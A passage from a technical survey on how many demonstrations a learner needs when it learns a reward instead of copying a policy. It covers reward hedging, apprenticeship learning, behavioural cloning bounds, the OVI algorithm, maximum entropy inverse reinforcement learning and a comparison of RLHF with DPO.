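Under the doubling rule, a single wrong demonstration would eliminate the true reward. For imperfect teachers, Joshi and colleagues use a softer update with a step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $r(x,*)$ is the best score available on question $x$ under reward $r$, the update is

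$$w(r) \leftarrow w(r)\,(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x,*) - r(x,\hat y)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x,*) - r(x,y)}.$$

The first exponent is how far the learner's answer falls short of the best, and the second is how far the teacher's does. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a wrong demonstration reduces the true reward's weight by 10%. This update also works for scores between 0 and 1.

Let $\Delta$ be an upper bound on how far the teacher's value falls below the best possible. The learner uses $\Delta$ to set the step size, and its guarantee becomes

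$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{6\Delta\,(8\ln|\mathcal{R}| + 6\ln(2/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{16\ln|\mathcal{R}| + 12\ln(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the first term disappears. Otherwise it eventually becomes the larger term, and halving the error then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With 1,000 rewards, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the learner needs 1,550 demonstrations from a perfect teacher, about 6,400 from a teacher who is right 98% of the time, and about 189,000 with no assumption about the teacher's quality ($\Delta = 1$). In each case, the learner is only trying to match the teacher's own score.

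*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate in general. The proof needs only one question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer 52% of the time, and the learner has to come within one percentage point of that accuracy. The learner must find out which answer the teacher slightly favours, which takes about 1,700 demonstrations at 95% confidence. If the split is 51 to 49 and the learner has to come within half a point, it takes about 6,800.

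The difficulty disappears if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts, since it can then give both without seeing any demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma extend this to any finite reward class. With $k \ge 2$ answers per question, their learner needs at most

$$\frac{3\ln|\mathcal{R}|/\ln k + 3\ln(1/\delta) + 1}{\varepsilon}$$

demonstrations, however bad the teacher is. With two answers, that is about 400 in the example that took 189,000. But this is an easier target, because it compares the better of the learner's two answers with the teacher's only one. It is a realistic target for computer code that developers can test, and less so for an essay with no reliable marker.

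### Where the method comes from

Methods that alternate between proposing a reward and improving a policy go back to Abbeel and Ng, whose algorithm handles tasks with many steps. Their reward is the weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot f(s)$ in state $s$, where the unknown list of weights $w$ has length at most 1. As *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) explains, the algorithm works with the expected features of a policy,

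$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. It estimates the expert's expected features by averaging over the demonstrations. The value of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so if the learner's expected features are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every allowed $w$. For example, if a learner has the same average number of collisions and spends the same time in each lane as the expert, it gets the same score however the true reward weighs collisions against lane position.

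The algorithm starts from a random policy. In each round it looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small lead. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this as a game between a classifier and a learner that tries to be indistinguishable from the expert. If the learner wins, the classifier can't tell the expert apart from a mixture of the policies the learner has tried.

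*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) explicitly treats the problem as a game and solves it with multiplicative weights, the family of methods that includes the doubling rule. The learner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case lead over the expert across all candidate rewards. If some policy beats the expert under every candidate reward, the learner can find one that does, so its policy can be substantially better than the expert's.

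Joshi and colleagues show that a one-step task with a finite reward class fits Syed and Schapire's setting if each candidate reward becomes one feature. The older analysis, suitably adapted, then implies that a number of demonstrations growing with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is enough. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm adds a faster rate when the teacher is optimal or nearly so, and it needs only one pass through the data.

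Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, instead update weights on policies. The table gives each method's error in one-step tasks after $m$ demonstrations, leaving out constants and, in the last row, some logarithmic factors. Joshi and colleagues derived the last two rows by adapting results for multi-step tasks.

| Method | Error after $m$ demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to halve the error |
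|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, optimal teacher | $\log(\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\delta)/m$ | 2 times as many |
| Joshi and colleagues, any teacher | $\sqrt{\log(\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\delta)/m}$ | 4 times as many |
| Syed and Schapire | $\sqrt{\log(\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\delta)/m}$ | 4 times as many |
| Moulin and colleagues | $\sqrt[4]{\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert\,\log\lvert\mathcal{Y}\rvert/m}$ | 16 times as many |

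The last row also depends on $|\mathcal{Y}|$, the number of possible answers. For answers of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,400. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether methods that put weights on policies can avoid this factor. The table doesn't show which method would work best in practice, because these are all upper bounds and Moulin and colleagues designed their algorithm for tasks with many steps.

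### The intermediate rewards are not the expert's reward

All these methods produce rewards along the way, but those rewards aren't estimates of what the expert wants, as the example with four rewards shows. After the first question, the two surviving rewards have a weight of 2 each, and their weighted sum gives a score of 4 to answer a, 2 to answer b and 0 to answer c. The true reward scores a and b equally, so the combined reward is false. It doesn't explain the teacher's behaviour either, because the teacher's next answer is b, which is second-best under the combined reward. The learner still answers correctly when it uses the combined reward to choose a.

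In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, each proposed reward depends on how the learner currently differs from the expert. If the current policy drives faster than the expert, the next reward may penalise speed. If the new policy is then too slow, the following reward may favour speed. Each reward scores the expert above the policies tried so far, but the expert need not be optimal under any of these rewards.

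Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish reward hedging from inverse reinforcement learning, although Abbeel and Ng use the latter term for a step of their own method. To test whether a learner has found a reward that explains the teacher, Joshi and colleagues suggest showing it either the teacher's answer to a new question or an unrelated wrong answer, and asking which it is. In the earlier example with two marking schemes, the strict scheme would pass this test and the lenient one would fail because it accepts both answers. The learner can't determine from the demonstrations which scheme to choose.

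### Infinite reward classes

The logarithm of $|\mathcal{R}|$ is no help if there are infinitely many candidates, as there are when a reward has continuous parameters. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a teacher who is always right, Pour and colleagues replace it with a version of the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing the questions and correct demonstrations. For a finite class it is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. If the dimension is $d$, the number of demonstrations needed is at most of order

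$$\frac{d + \log(1/(\varepsilon\delta))}{\varepsilon}.$$

The dimension is zero exactly when every question has an answer that all the candidates accept, even if there are infinitely many candidates.

This dimension can also be infinite for very simple classes. Suppose each question is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "low" below an unknown cutoff and "high" above it. An opponent can keep asking about the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be, and declare the learner wrong every time. With random questions, however, about 35 demonstrations are enough to get 90% of new questions right with 95% confidence. A finite dimension guarantees that a class is learnable, but an infinite one doesn't mean that learning from demonstrations of random questions will fail. This leaves open how many demonstrations are needed for many natural continuous classes, including those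 that neural networks define.

*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the correct answers are those given by an unknown subset of known rules. With ten rules, a learner can treat each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets as a candidate reward, and the doubling rule then makes at most 9 mistakes. Shao and colleagues' first bound, which they describe as loose, allows 637. They also characterise exactly which infinite sets of rules are learnable, and show that if the correct answers don't come from a fixed subset of the rules, the number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only two rules.

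### The computing cost

The doubling rule needs few demonstrations, but a direct implementation stores and updates a weight for every candidate reward. Its running time and memory are linear in $|\mathcal{R}|$, and so exponential in the number of parameters. A reward model with ten 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{320}$ settings, or about $10^{96}$. By the bound above, about 36,000 demonstrations would be enough to learn from this class with an error of 0.1, but no computer could store the weights. The learner also has to find the answer with the largest total weight, which for a language model means searching through all possible texts.

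Some reward classes avoid the first problem because of their structure. If the reward is a weighted average of 1,000 known features, Syed and Schapire's method needs only one weight per feature, although there are infinitely many such averages. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert on every feature also comes within $\varepsilon$ on any weighted average of them. But someone has to supply the features, and a general neural network doesn't have this structure.

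Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical, but leave open how to design them. Chakraborty and Ma leave open whether their guarantees still hold if the learner only approximates the best answers and the weight updates. Language models also require a choice of reward class. Pretraining gives a developer a starting policy but no list of rewards, and Joshi and colleagues ask how to build such a list from what the pretrained model has learned.

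## Does the saving survive when a task has many steps?

The guarantees for small reward classes cover tasks with one question and one answer. In driving, which has many steps, a learner that drifts towards the kerb sees a view that a good driver's recordings don't contain. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from what it has seen. Researchers call this compounding error, and it has long been an argument for learning a reward instead of copying. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, lists advantages of inverse reinforcement learning, including that its errors can grow more slowly with the length of the task.

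### How mistakes compound

Suppose a task has $H$ steps (its horizon) and gives one point for every step on the expert's path. A copy of the expert has a 0.1% chance of leaving the path at each step, and earns nothing after it leaves. It loses about 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the copy has more chances to leave the path and more points to lose afterwards. If a mistake at one step didn't affect later steps, the average losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

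One remedy is to question the expert during training. In the DAgger algorithm (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the learner acts, and the expert then gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Another remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner practises in the environment and finds out where its mistakes lead.

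### Why maximum likelihood avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioural cloning often needs neither remedy. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. If the expert $\tilde\pi$ always takes the same action in the same state, and the class $\Pi$ contains its policy, then maximum likelihood on $m$ trajectories gives a policy $\hat\pi$ with

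$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8 R_{\max}\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 850 trajectories bring the loss below 10% of the largest possible total, whether each trajectory has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step pays up to one point, the loss in points grows in proportion to $H$ and not to its square.

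The older analysis was too pessimistic because it measured mistakes per step. In trajectories of 100 steps, a candidate policy that disagrees with the expert exactly once in 10% of trajectories has the same error rate per step, 0.1%, as one that disagrees at every step in 0.1% of trajectories. The first policy is dangerous because a single mistake can ruin the rest of a trajectory, but it would soon be ruled out, since the chance that it agrees with 100 demonstrations is about 1 in 38,000. The second would probably agree with all 100, but it ruins only one trajectory in a thousand.

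The proof therefore bounds the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a trajectory. This probability is the same along the learner's path as along the expert's, because the two paths coincide until the first disagreement. The learner loses no reward on trajectories without a disagreement and at most $R_{\max}$ on the others. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the horizon.

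The result requires that the log-cardinality of $\Pi$ not grow with $H$, which usually means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth can return, and questioning the expert can then help. If the expert chooses its actions at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the learner can question the expert.

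When the conditions hold, a long horizon alone is not a reason to learn a reward. Foster, Block and Misra construct a task with two states, two candidate policies and two candidate rewards in which no method can bring the error below a constant times $H/m$, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can query the expert. But their guarantee for cloning depends on $\log|\Pi|$, so it doesn't help a learner who knows roughly what the expert wants but has no small class of policies that contains the expert's policy.

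### A known destination without a map

In a one-step task, a learner that knows the reward exactly needs no demonstrations, since it can give the answer with the highest score. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this stops being true with only two steps if the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to actions.

Their example is like driving without a map while knowing what every place is worth. The driver starts at one of many junctions, each with two roads, one leading to a good place worth 1 point and the other to a bad place worth nothing. At one common junction the right road is always the same, but at each of $X$ rare junctions it could be either, and it can't be inferred from the right road at any other junction.

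In each round of learning, the driver starts at a random junction, takes a road, sees where it leads and may ask the expert which road to take. Either kind of information settles the matter for that junction. At a junction that has never come up, the driver can only guess, and is wrong half the time. If the target error is $\varepsilon$, Viano and colleagues give each rare junction a probability of $4\varepsilon/X$. After $n$ rounds, the expected loss, averaged over all possible maps, is then at least

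$$2\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{4\varepsilon}{X}\right)^n.$$

Reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes at least $X/(8\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $X$ is the number of rare junctions. With 1,000 rare junctions and a target error of 0.05, this means at least 2,500 rounds, even though the reward class contains only the true reward and so has a log-cardinality of zero.

The learner can tell from the reward which states are good, but not which actions lead to them. There are $2^X$ possible maps, so the learner also needs about $X$ bits of information to identify the dynamics (their log-cardinality), which a one-step task doesn't require. This is a worst case. Real roads have signs and regular layouts, and a driver who has seen some junctions can make good guesses about others. But relying on these regularities requires additional assumptions about the environment, and no assumption about the reward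 can replace them.

### What a value function adds

The expert value function contains the information that the reward lacks. At each junction it is 1 for the right road and 0 for the wrong one. A learner with a small class of candidate value functions might therefore need less data. But a class that covers every possible map in this example needs $2^X$ value functions, so assuming a small class means making a joint assumption about the reward, the dynamics and the expert.

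Viano and colleagues set out which assumptions are enough when a task has more than one step. In the table, "yes" means that the number of demonstrations or rounds needed grows only polynomially with the log-cardinality of the class, the horizon, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. For the value-function method, this number also depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

| What the learner's small class contains | Demonstrations only | Questions to the expert along the learner's own path |
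|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (behavioural cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

Value classes can be far smaller than policy classes. In one of their examples, a robot's camera image is a string of $n$ bits that hides one relevant bit. The expert works out this bit and takes action 0 or action 1 accordingly. Actions 0 and 1 are equally good given what the expert does next, and action 2 is bad. To copy the expert, the learner must find the rule that extracts the hidden bit. With only ten bits per image, a policy class that contains every such expert has a log-cardinality of at least 1,013 bits. All these experts have the same value function, which belongs to a class with two parameters.

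Viano and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the example. A robot that always takes action 0 does as well as possible in all these tasks, so doing them well isn't hard even though the policy is hard to copy.

### Why recordings are not enough

A learner that has only demonstrations may be unable to choose correctly between even two candidate value functions. Suppose a task begins with a choice between a main road, which leads straight to the end, and a side road, which leads to a fork where one turn is harmless and the other loses 1 point. The expert knows which turn is harmless, so both roads have the same value for the expert, who happens to always take the main road. The two candidates agree about the first choice but disagree about the fork, which no demonstration shows.

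A method that derives its policy from values alone chooses equally valuable roads equally often, so it takes the side road half the time. Once there, it takes the wrong turn half the time, averaged over the two possibilities, and so loses 1/4 of a point on average however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues prove this for a broad family of methods, including several that practitioners use.

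Behavioural cloning would succeed here by always taking the main road. Viano and colleagues use a larger version with many starting states to rule out every method that relies on demonstrations alone. In this version, the expert could have settled on any of about $2^X$ optimal policies. Copying then works only from starting states that appear in the demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations must be of order $X/\varepsilon$, even though there are still only two candidate value functions. A learner that could query the expert once at the fork would be able to identify the true one.

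Stronger assumptions remove the obstacle. Demonstrations are enough if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover every state the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues don't consider this easy to satisfy in practice. Moulin and colleagues' offline method, SPOIL, instead needs a function class that contains the value function of every policy the learner might try, not just the expert's. A bigger class doesn't necessarily meet this requirement, because every function added to it can lead the learner to try new policies.

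### Questions along the learner's own path

OVI, the algorithm that Viano and colleagues propose, starts from an exact formula for the gap between the expert and a learner with policy $\pi$:

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x_h \sim \pi}\left[Q_h(x_h, \tilde a_h) - Q_h(x_h, a_h)\right]$$

Here $Q_h$ is the expert value function at step $h$, $\tilde a_h$ is the action the expert would take in state $x_h$, and $a_h$ is the learner's action. The formula uses the states the learner reaches, so the learner needs information about what the expert would do in those states.

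OVI trains the policy one step at a time, starting with the first. For step $h$, it runs the policy it has already trained for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It begins with a policy that chooses every action equally often. It then looks for the candidate value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the largest margin, and makes the actions that score well under this candidate more likely:

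$$\pi_h(a \mid x) \leftarrow \frac{\pi_h(a \mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b}\pi_h(b \mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,b)}}$$

After repeating this many times with a small step size $\eta$, OVI averages the policies and moves on to the next step. As in reward hedging, the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate. Working one step at a time keeps the states at step $h$ fixed while the policy for that step changes, because those states depend only on earlier actions.

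The guarantee may require many questions to the expert. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the number of questions grows, ignoring some logarithmic factors, like $H^5\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^4$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the class of value functions. Halving the error could take 16 times as many questions, and doubling the horizon could take 32 times as many. A variant reduces these factors to 4 and 8 but doesn't reduce the amount of practice. Cloning would be better for a learner with a good, small policy class.

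### Experiments with small networks

A neural network much smaller than the expert's probably can't represent the expert's policy exactly, so Viano and colleagues varied the size of the learner's network to test whether learning values helps when the learner can't copy the expert. They trained experts on four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium library: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had the same depth and between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds, in each of which the expert labelled one of the learner's trajectories. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

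With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the number of units decreased. OVI had the best results across the range and still did well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI. Learning values mattered more on the cart and the two-link arm, where OVI and SPOIL clearly beat cloning and DAgger, which copy actions. Querying the expert mattered more on the pendulum and the spacecraft, where OVI and DAgger did better than the other two methods.

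In a separate experiment in an artificial environment, DAgger's behaviour gradually became more like the expert's. OVI reached the expert's score much sooner, but its trajectories stayed the same distance from the expert's throughout.

These results support the claim that a small network can do as well as an expert it can't copy. They are weaker evidence about the theorem, because the experiments used a simplified version of OVI that trains one policy for all steps at once. Viano and colleagues also found that OVI did better when they added states from the expert's trajectories to the learner's own. The main comparison varies the size of the network and keeps the amount of data fixed, so it doesn't measure how many demonstrations a reward or a value function saves.

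### Practice in place of demonstrations

The driver without a map can learn as much by trying a road and seeing where it leads as by asking the expert, and can use the known reward to judge whether the place is good. With about $X/\varepsilon$ practice runs, up to a constant, the driver needs no demonstrations. Knowing the reward can therefore still reduce the number of demonstrations needed in a task with many steps, but the learner has to interact with the environment instead.

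When the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Espinosa Dice and colleagues restate a theorem by Jia and others showing that, for a horizon $H$ and any number $C$ up to $2^H$, there are tasks with two actions and a class of $C$ policies in which finding a policy within 1/4 of optimal takes on the order of $C$ queries, either to a simulator of the environment or to the expert. With 20 steps, $C$ can be about a million, although the log-cardinality of the class is only 20 bits. The theorem holds even if the learner knows the true reward and the expert reveals the value of any action on request. A learner with only recorded actions has less information, so efficient inverse reinforcement learning is impossible without further assumptions.

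Even when the class does contain the expert's policy, the older methods trade off the number of interactions against the growth of errors. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning solves a new reinforcement learning problem for each reward it proposes, which can take exponentially many interactions. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations, but under their guarantee errors can again grow quadratically.

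Espinosa Dice and colleagues give a condition under which such a learner avoids both problems, which they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take any policy in the class and any candidate reward, and find the best possible change of action in each state that the expert visits. Some policy in the class must gain nearly as much, on average over those states, as making all these changes would. Let $\varepsilon_\Pi$ be the largest shortfall. With unlimited demonstrations, the average policy $\bar\pi$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

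$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\bar\pi) \le H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\varepsilon_\Pi + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error in each round's search for a policy, which the learner can reduce with more practice. If $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded as tasks get longer, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. In the worst case $\varepsilon_\Pi$ equals $H$, and the growth is quadratic again.

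The class doesn't have to contain the expert's policy, but it must contain good responses even to rewards the expert never had. The class of all possible policies satisfies this condition perfectly, while a small class chosen because it fits the expert may fail. The logarithm of $|\mathcal{R}|$ also appears in this bound, but it determines the number of training rounds, not the number of demonstrations.

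Several teams found little benefit in starting adversarial imitation learning from a cloned policy to save practice. This method trains a reward alongside the policy. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the initial reward. If the policy starts out good but the reward is random, the first updates train the policy towards the wrong goal.

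Their solution takes both starting points from a single run of behavioural cloning. The initial reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the cloned policy gives it. To justify this, they assume that the expert chooses actions at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. The expert's log-probabilities then satisfy

$$\log\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) - U(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right],$$

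where $s'$ is the next state and $U(s)$ measures how good state $s$ is for the expert. Along a trajectory, the $U$ terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. The log-probabilities therefore give the same differences in value between policies as the true reward does, even though they are a different reward.

On eight simulated control tasks, this method learned at least as fast as earlier ones, and on four of them it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer interactions. Pretraining the policy alone gave about the same speed as no pretraining. The theorem covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions. Its bound improves on the one for policy pretraining in the number of interactions, but both bounds contain the same term for the number of demonstrations, and that term grows with the number of states. The method has to model the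 expert's behaviour before it has a reward, so it can't benefit when the reward is simpler than the behaviour.

### When the dynamics are known

With a map, the driver could read off the right road at every junction. Syed and Schapire's method uses this kind of knowledge for tasks in general. According to Viano and colleagues, if the learner knows the dynamics and the reward is a weighted average of $d$ known features, the number of expert trajectories it needs grows like $H^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of any policy class. So the saving from a small reward class survives in tasks with many steps, provided the learner can predict what its actions will do.

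A language model that writes an answer is in this position, because each token it chooses is simply added to the text so far. Joshi and colleagues' one-step guarantee therefore applies if we treat the whole answer as a single action. Viano and colleagues note that their lower bound for known rewards does not apply here.

The remaining issue is how much computation the learner needs. OVI would replace the search through all possible answers with a series of choices between single tokens, and it wouldn't have to store a weight for every candidate reward. But the learner needs a class that contains the expert's value function for unfinished answers, which is harder to represent than a reward for finished ones. It also needs an expert that can continue any text the learner has begun, such as a larger model teaching a smaller one. A book of worked solutions isn't enough. Viano and colleagues have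 not tested OVI on language models.

The dynamics are no longer known when a model runs programs, searches the web or talks to someone, because part of the text then comes from outside the model. A model that knows which outcome the user wants may still not know which command will produce it. The lower bound could in principle apply in these cases, but how much it matters depends on how well the model can already predict the replies. A model that has read a lot of computer output is in a far better position than the driver at an unknown junction.

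## Is there still a saving when the reward model is as large as the policy?

The effect of adding a token to a text is known, so learning a reward could take fewer demonstrations than learning a policy if the reward class were small. Reward models for language models are rarely small, because developers usually build one by taking the language model itself and replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single score. The reward model then has about as many parameters as the policy, so the two classes have about the same log-cardinality, and the bounds based on class size show no saving.

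Another objection applies to reward models of any size. The learner computes the reward from the demonstrations and the policy from the reward. According to the data processing inequality, computation on data can't add information about their source. A learned reward therefore can't contain more information about what the expert wants than the demonstrations do, and it may contain less. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise both objections in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ask why developers of the strongest language models train a reward model anyway.

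The inequality is correct, but a learner can have information and use it badly. In the earlier example with ten and eleven correct answers, maximum likelihood is right only one time in ten, while reward hedging is always right using the same demonstrations. The inequality also doesn't limit what a learner can work out for itself. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows the rules still has a lot to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this kind of puzzle to information theory's standard assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

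That leaves the objection about size, which is harder to answer because a reward can itself be a generative model of the demonstrator.

### A reward that defines a policy

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and others proposed in 2008, assumes that the expert chooses at random but favours trajectories with a high reward. If the environment responds predictably to actions, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

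$$P_r(\tau) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(r(\tau')).$$

The sum $Z$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the expert takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The learner picks the reward that gives the demonstrations the highest probability.

A maximum entropy reward describes habits as well as goals. The teacher who factorises 70% of the time, uses the formula 25% of the time and completes the square 5% of the time would get full marks for all three methods. But to produce those proportions, the reward for factorising has to be 1.03 higher than for the formula and 2.64 higher than for completing the square. The saving in one-step tasks came from many policies fitting the same reward. The maximum entropy assumption removes that saving because it matches each reward with exactly one policy.

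The assumption can also mislead the learner. If accepted answers have a reward of 0 and rejected ones a reward of minus infinity, the formula gives the policy that chooses uniformly among accepted answers. In the example with ten and eleven answers, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would therefore select the wrong marking scheme.

As in Xu and colleagues' method, a policy's log-probabilities, added up along the trajectory, can serve as a reward:

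$$r_\pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For the three routes, this gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each value is the original reward minus $\log Z$, which is 2.41, so the differences between routes are the same. A language model is therefore also a reward model whose partition function is always 1.

### Energy functions and adversarial training

For most other rewards, $Z$ is very hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. Energy-based models have the same difficulty. These are generative models that assign an energy to each image, text or trajectory and make those with low energy more likely. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative of the reward.

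One solution is to estimate $Z$ by sampling trajectories from a policy $q$:

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

The estimate is most reliable when $q$ is close to $P_r$. The learner therefore alternates between improving the reward and training $q$ to earn that reward while staying as random as possible.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that this procedure is a form of adversarial training, in which the learner tries to fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier estimates the probability that a trajectory came from the expert as

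$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))/Z}{\exp(r(\tau))/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

Training this classifier changes $r$ in the same direction as maximum likelihood, and training the policy to fool it is the same as maximising reward plus randomness. This kind of adversarial imitation therefore fits a generative model by maximum likelihood. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses an ordinary classifier that doesn't include $q$, and Finn and colleagues point out that the reward then can't be recovered from the classifier.

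They also explain why the indirect route might produce better behaviour. Suppose a writer uses British spelling in half of all texts and American spelling in the other half, but the learner's policy can only choose the spelling of each word independently. Maximum likelihood gives each spelling a probability of 1/2, so a text that contains the words "colour" and "grey", in either spelling, mixes the two systems half the time. A policy trained on an accurate reward avoids mixtures, which score very low, by always using the same system.

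For this to work, the reward model has to represent something the policy can't. Finn and colleagues think this is realistic because a flexible energy function is generally easier to design than an equally flexible model that generates samples directly. But this advantage comes from a *richer* reward class, and it concerns what a limited policy can do even with unlimited demonstrations, so it isn't evidence that fewer demonstrations are enough.

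### When the detour leads back to the start

Swamy and colleagues worked mainly with preferences. A preference is a pair of answers to the same question with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learner first fits a reward to the preferences, usually under the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives answer $\tau_1$ a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(r(\tau_2)-r(\tau_1))}$$

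of being preferred to $\tau_2$. The learner then trains a policy to earn the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It puts the policy's own log-probabilities, measured relative to those of a starting policy, into the same formula and adjusts the policy to fit the preferences. Researchers call it an offline method because the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

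Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same result under certain conditions. In the simplest version, there is no starting policy, both routes find exact optima, and the reward class contains exactly the rewards $r_\pi$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class. Both routes then optimize the same criterion over the same set of rewards, so they give the same reward, $r_{\hat\pi}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the offline route returns.

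The reward route still has to turn $r_{\hat\pi}$ into a policy. It maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of randomness, and for a given question this objective equals

$$\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_r).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the reward $r_{\hat\pi}$, the distribution $P_r$ is the one that $\hat\pi$ produces, so the best policy is $\hat\pi$, and reinforcement learning returns the policy that the offline route had already found. This holds for any number of preferences, however well they cover the possible answers. A version with a starting policy holds if the policy class also contains the best-fitting policies overall.

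For demonstrations, they prove a related result about SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own answers contribute nothing on average, because its probabilities add up to 1 and so can't all rise or fall together. This result needs no assumption about reward or policy classes.

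### The same preferences, different results

In practice, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 preferences. The reward model and the policy were the same size, started from the same fine-tuned model and saw the same preferences. For the reward route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, which the offline route also used. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the win rates from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in per cent.

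| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online, starting from the offline model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The online route won by about six points at both sizes with the same number of training steps. Each evaluation used 600 posts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about two points. Since the results are averaged over three training runs, the six-point gap is unlikely to be only noise, but the difference between the two online results for the larger model could be noise.

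The online route also needed up to 2.3 million generated summaries. It used no extra human data, but a lot of extra practice.

The experiment doesn't quite meet the conditions of the theorem. An ordinary reward model reads the whole answer and outputs one number, while a policy's reward is a sum of one term per token. Two networks of the same size can express different sets of rewards, and some of those rewards can be easier to learn than others.

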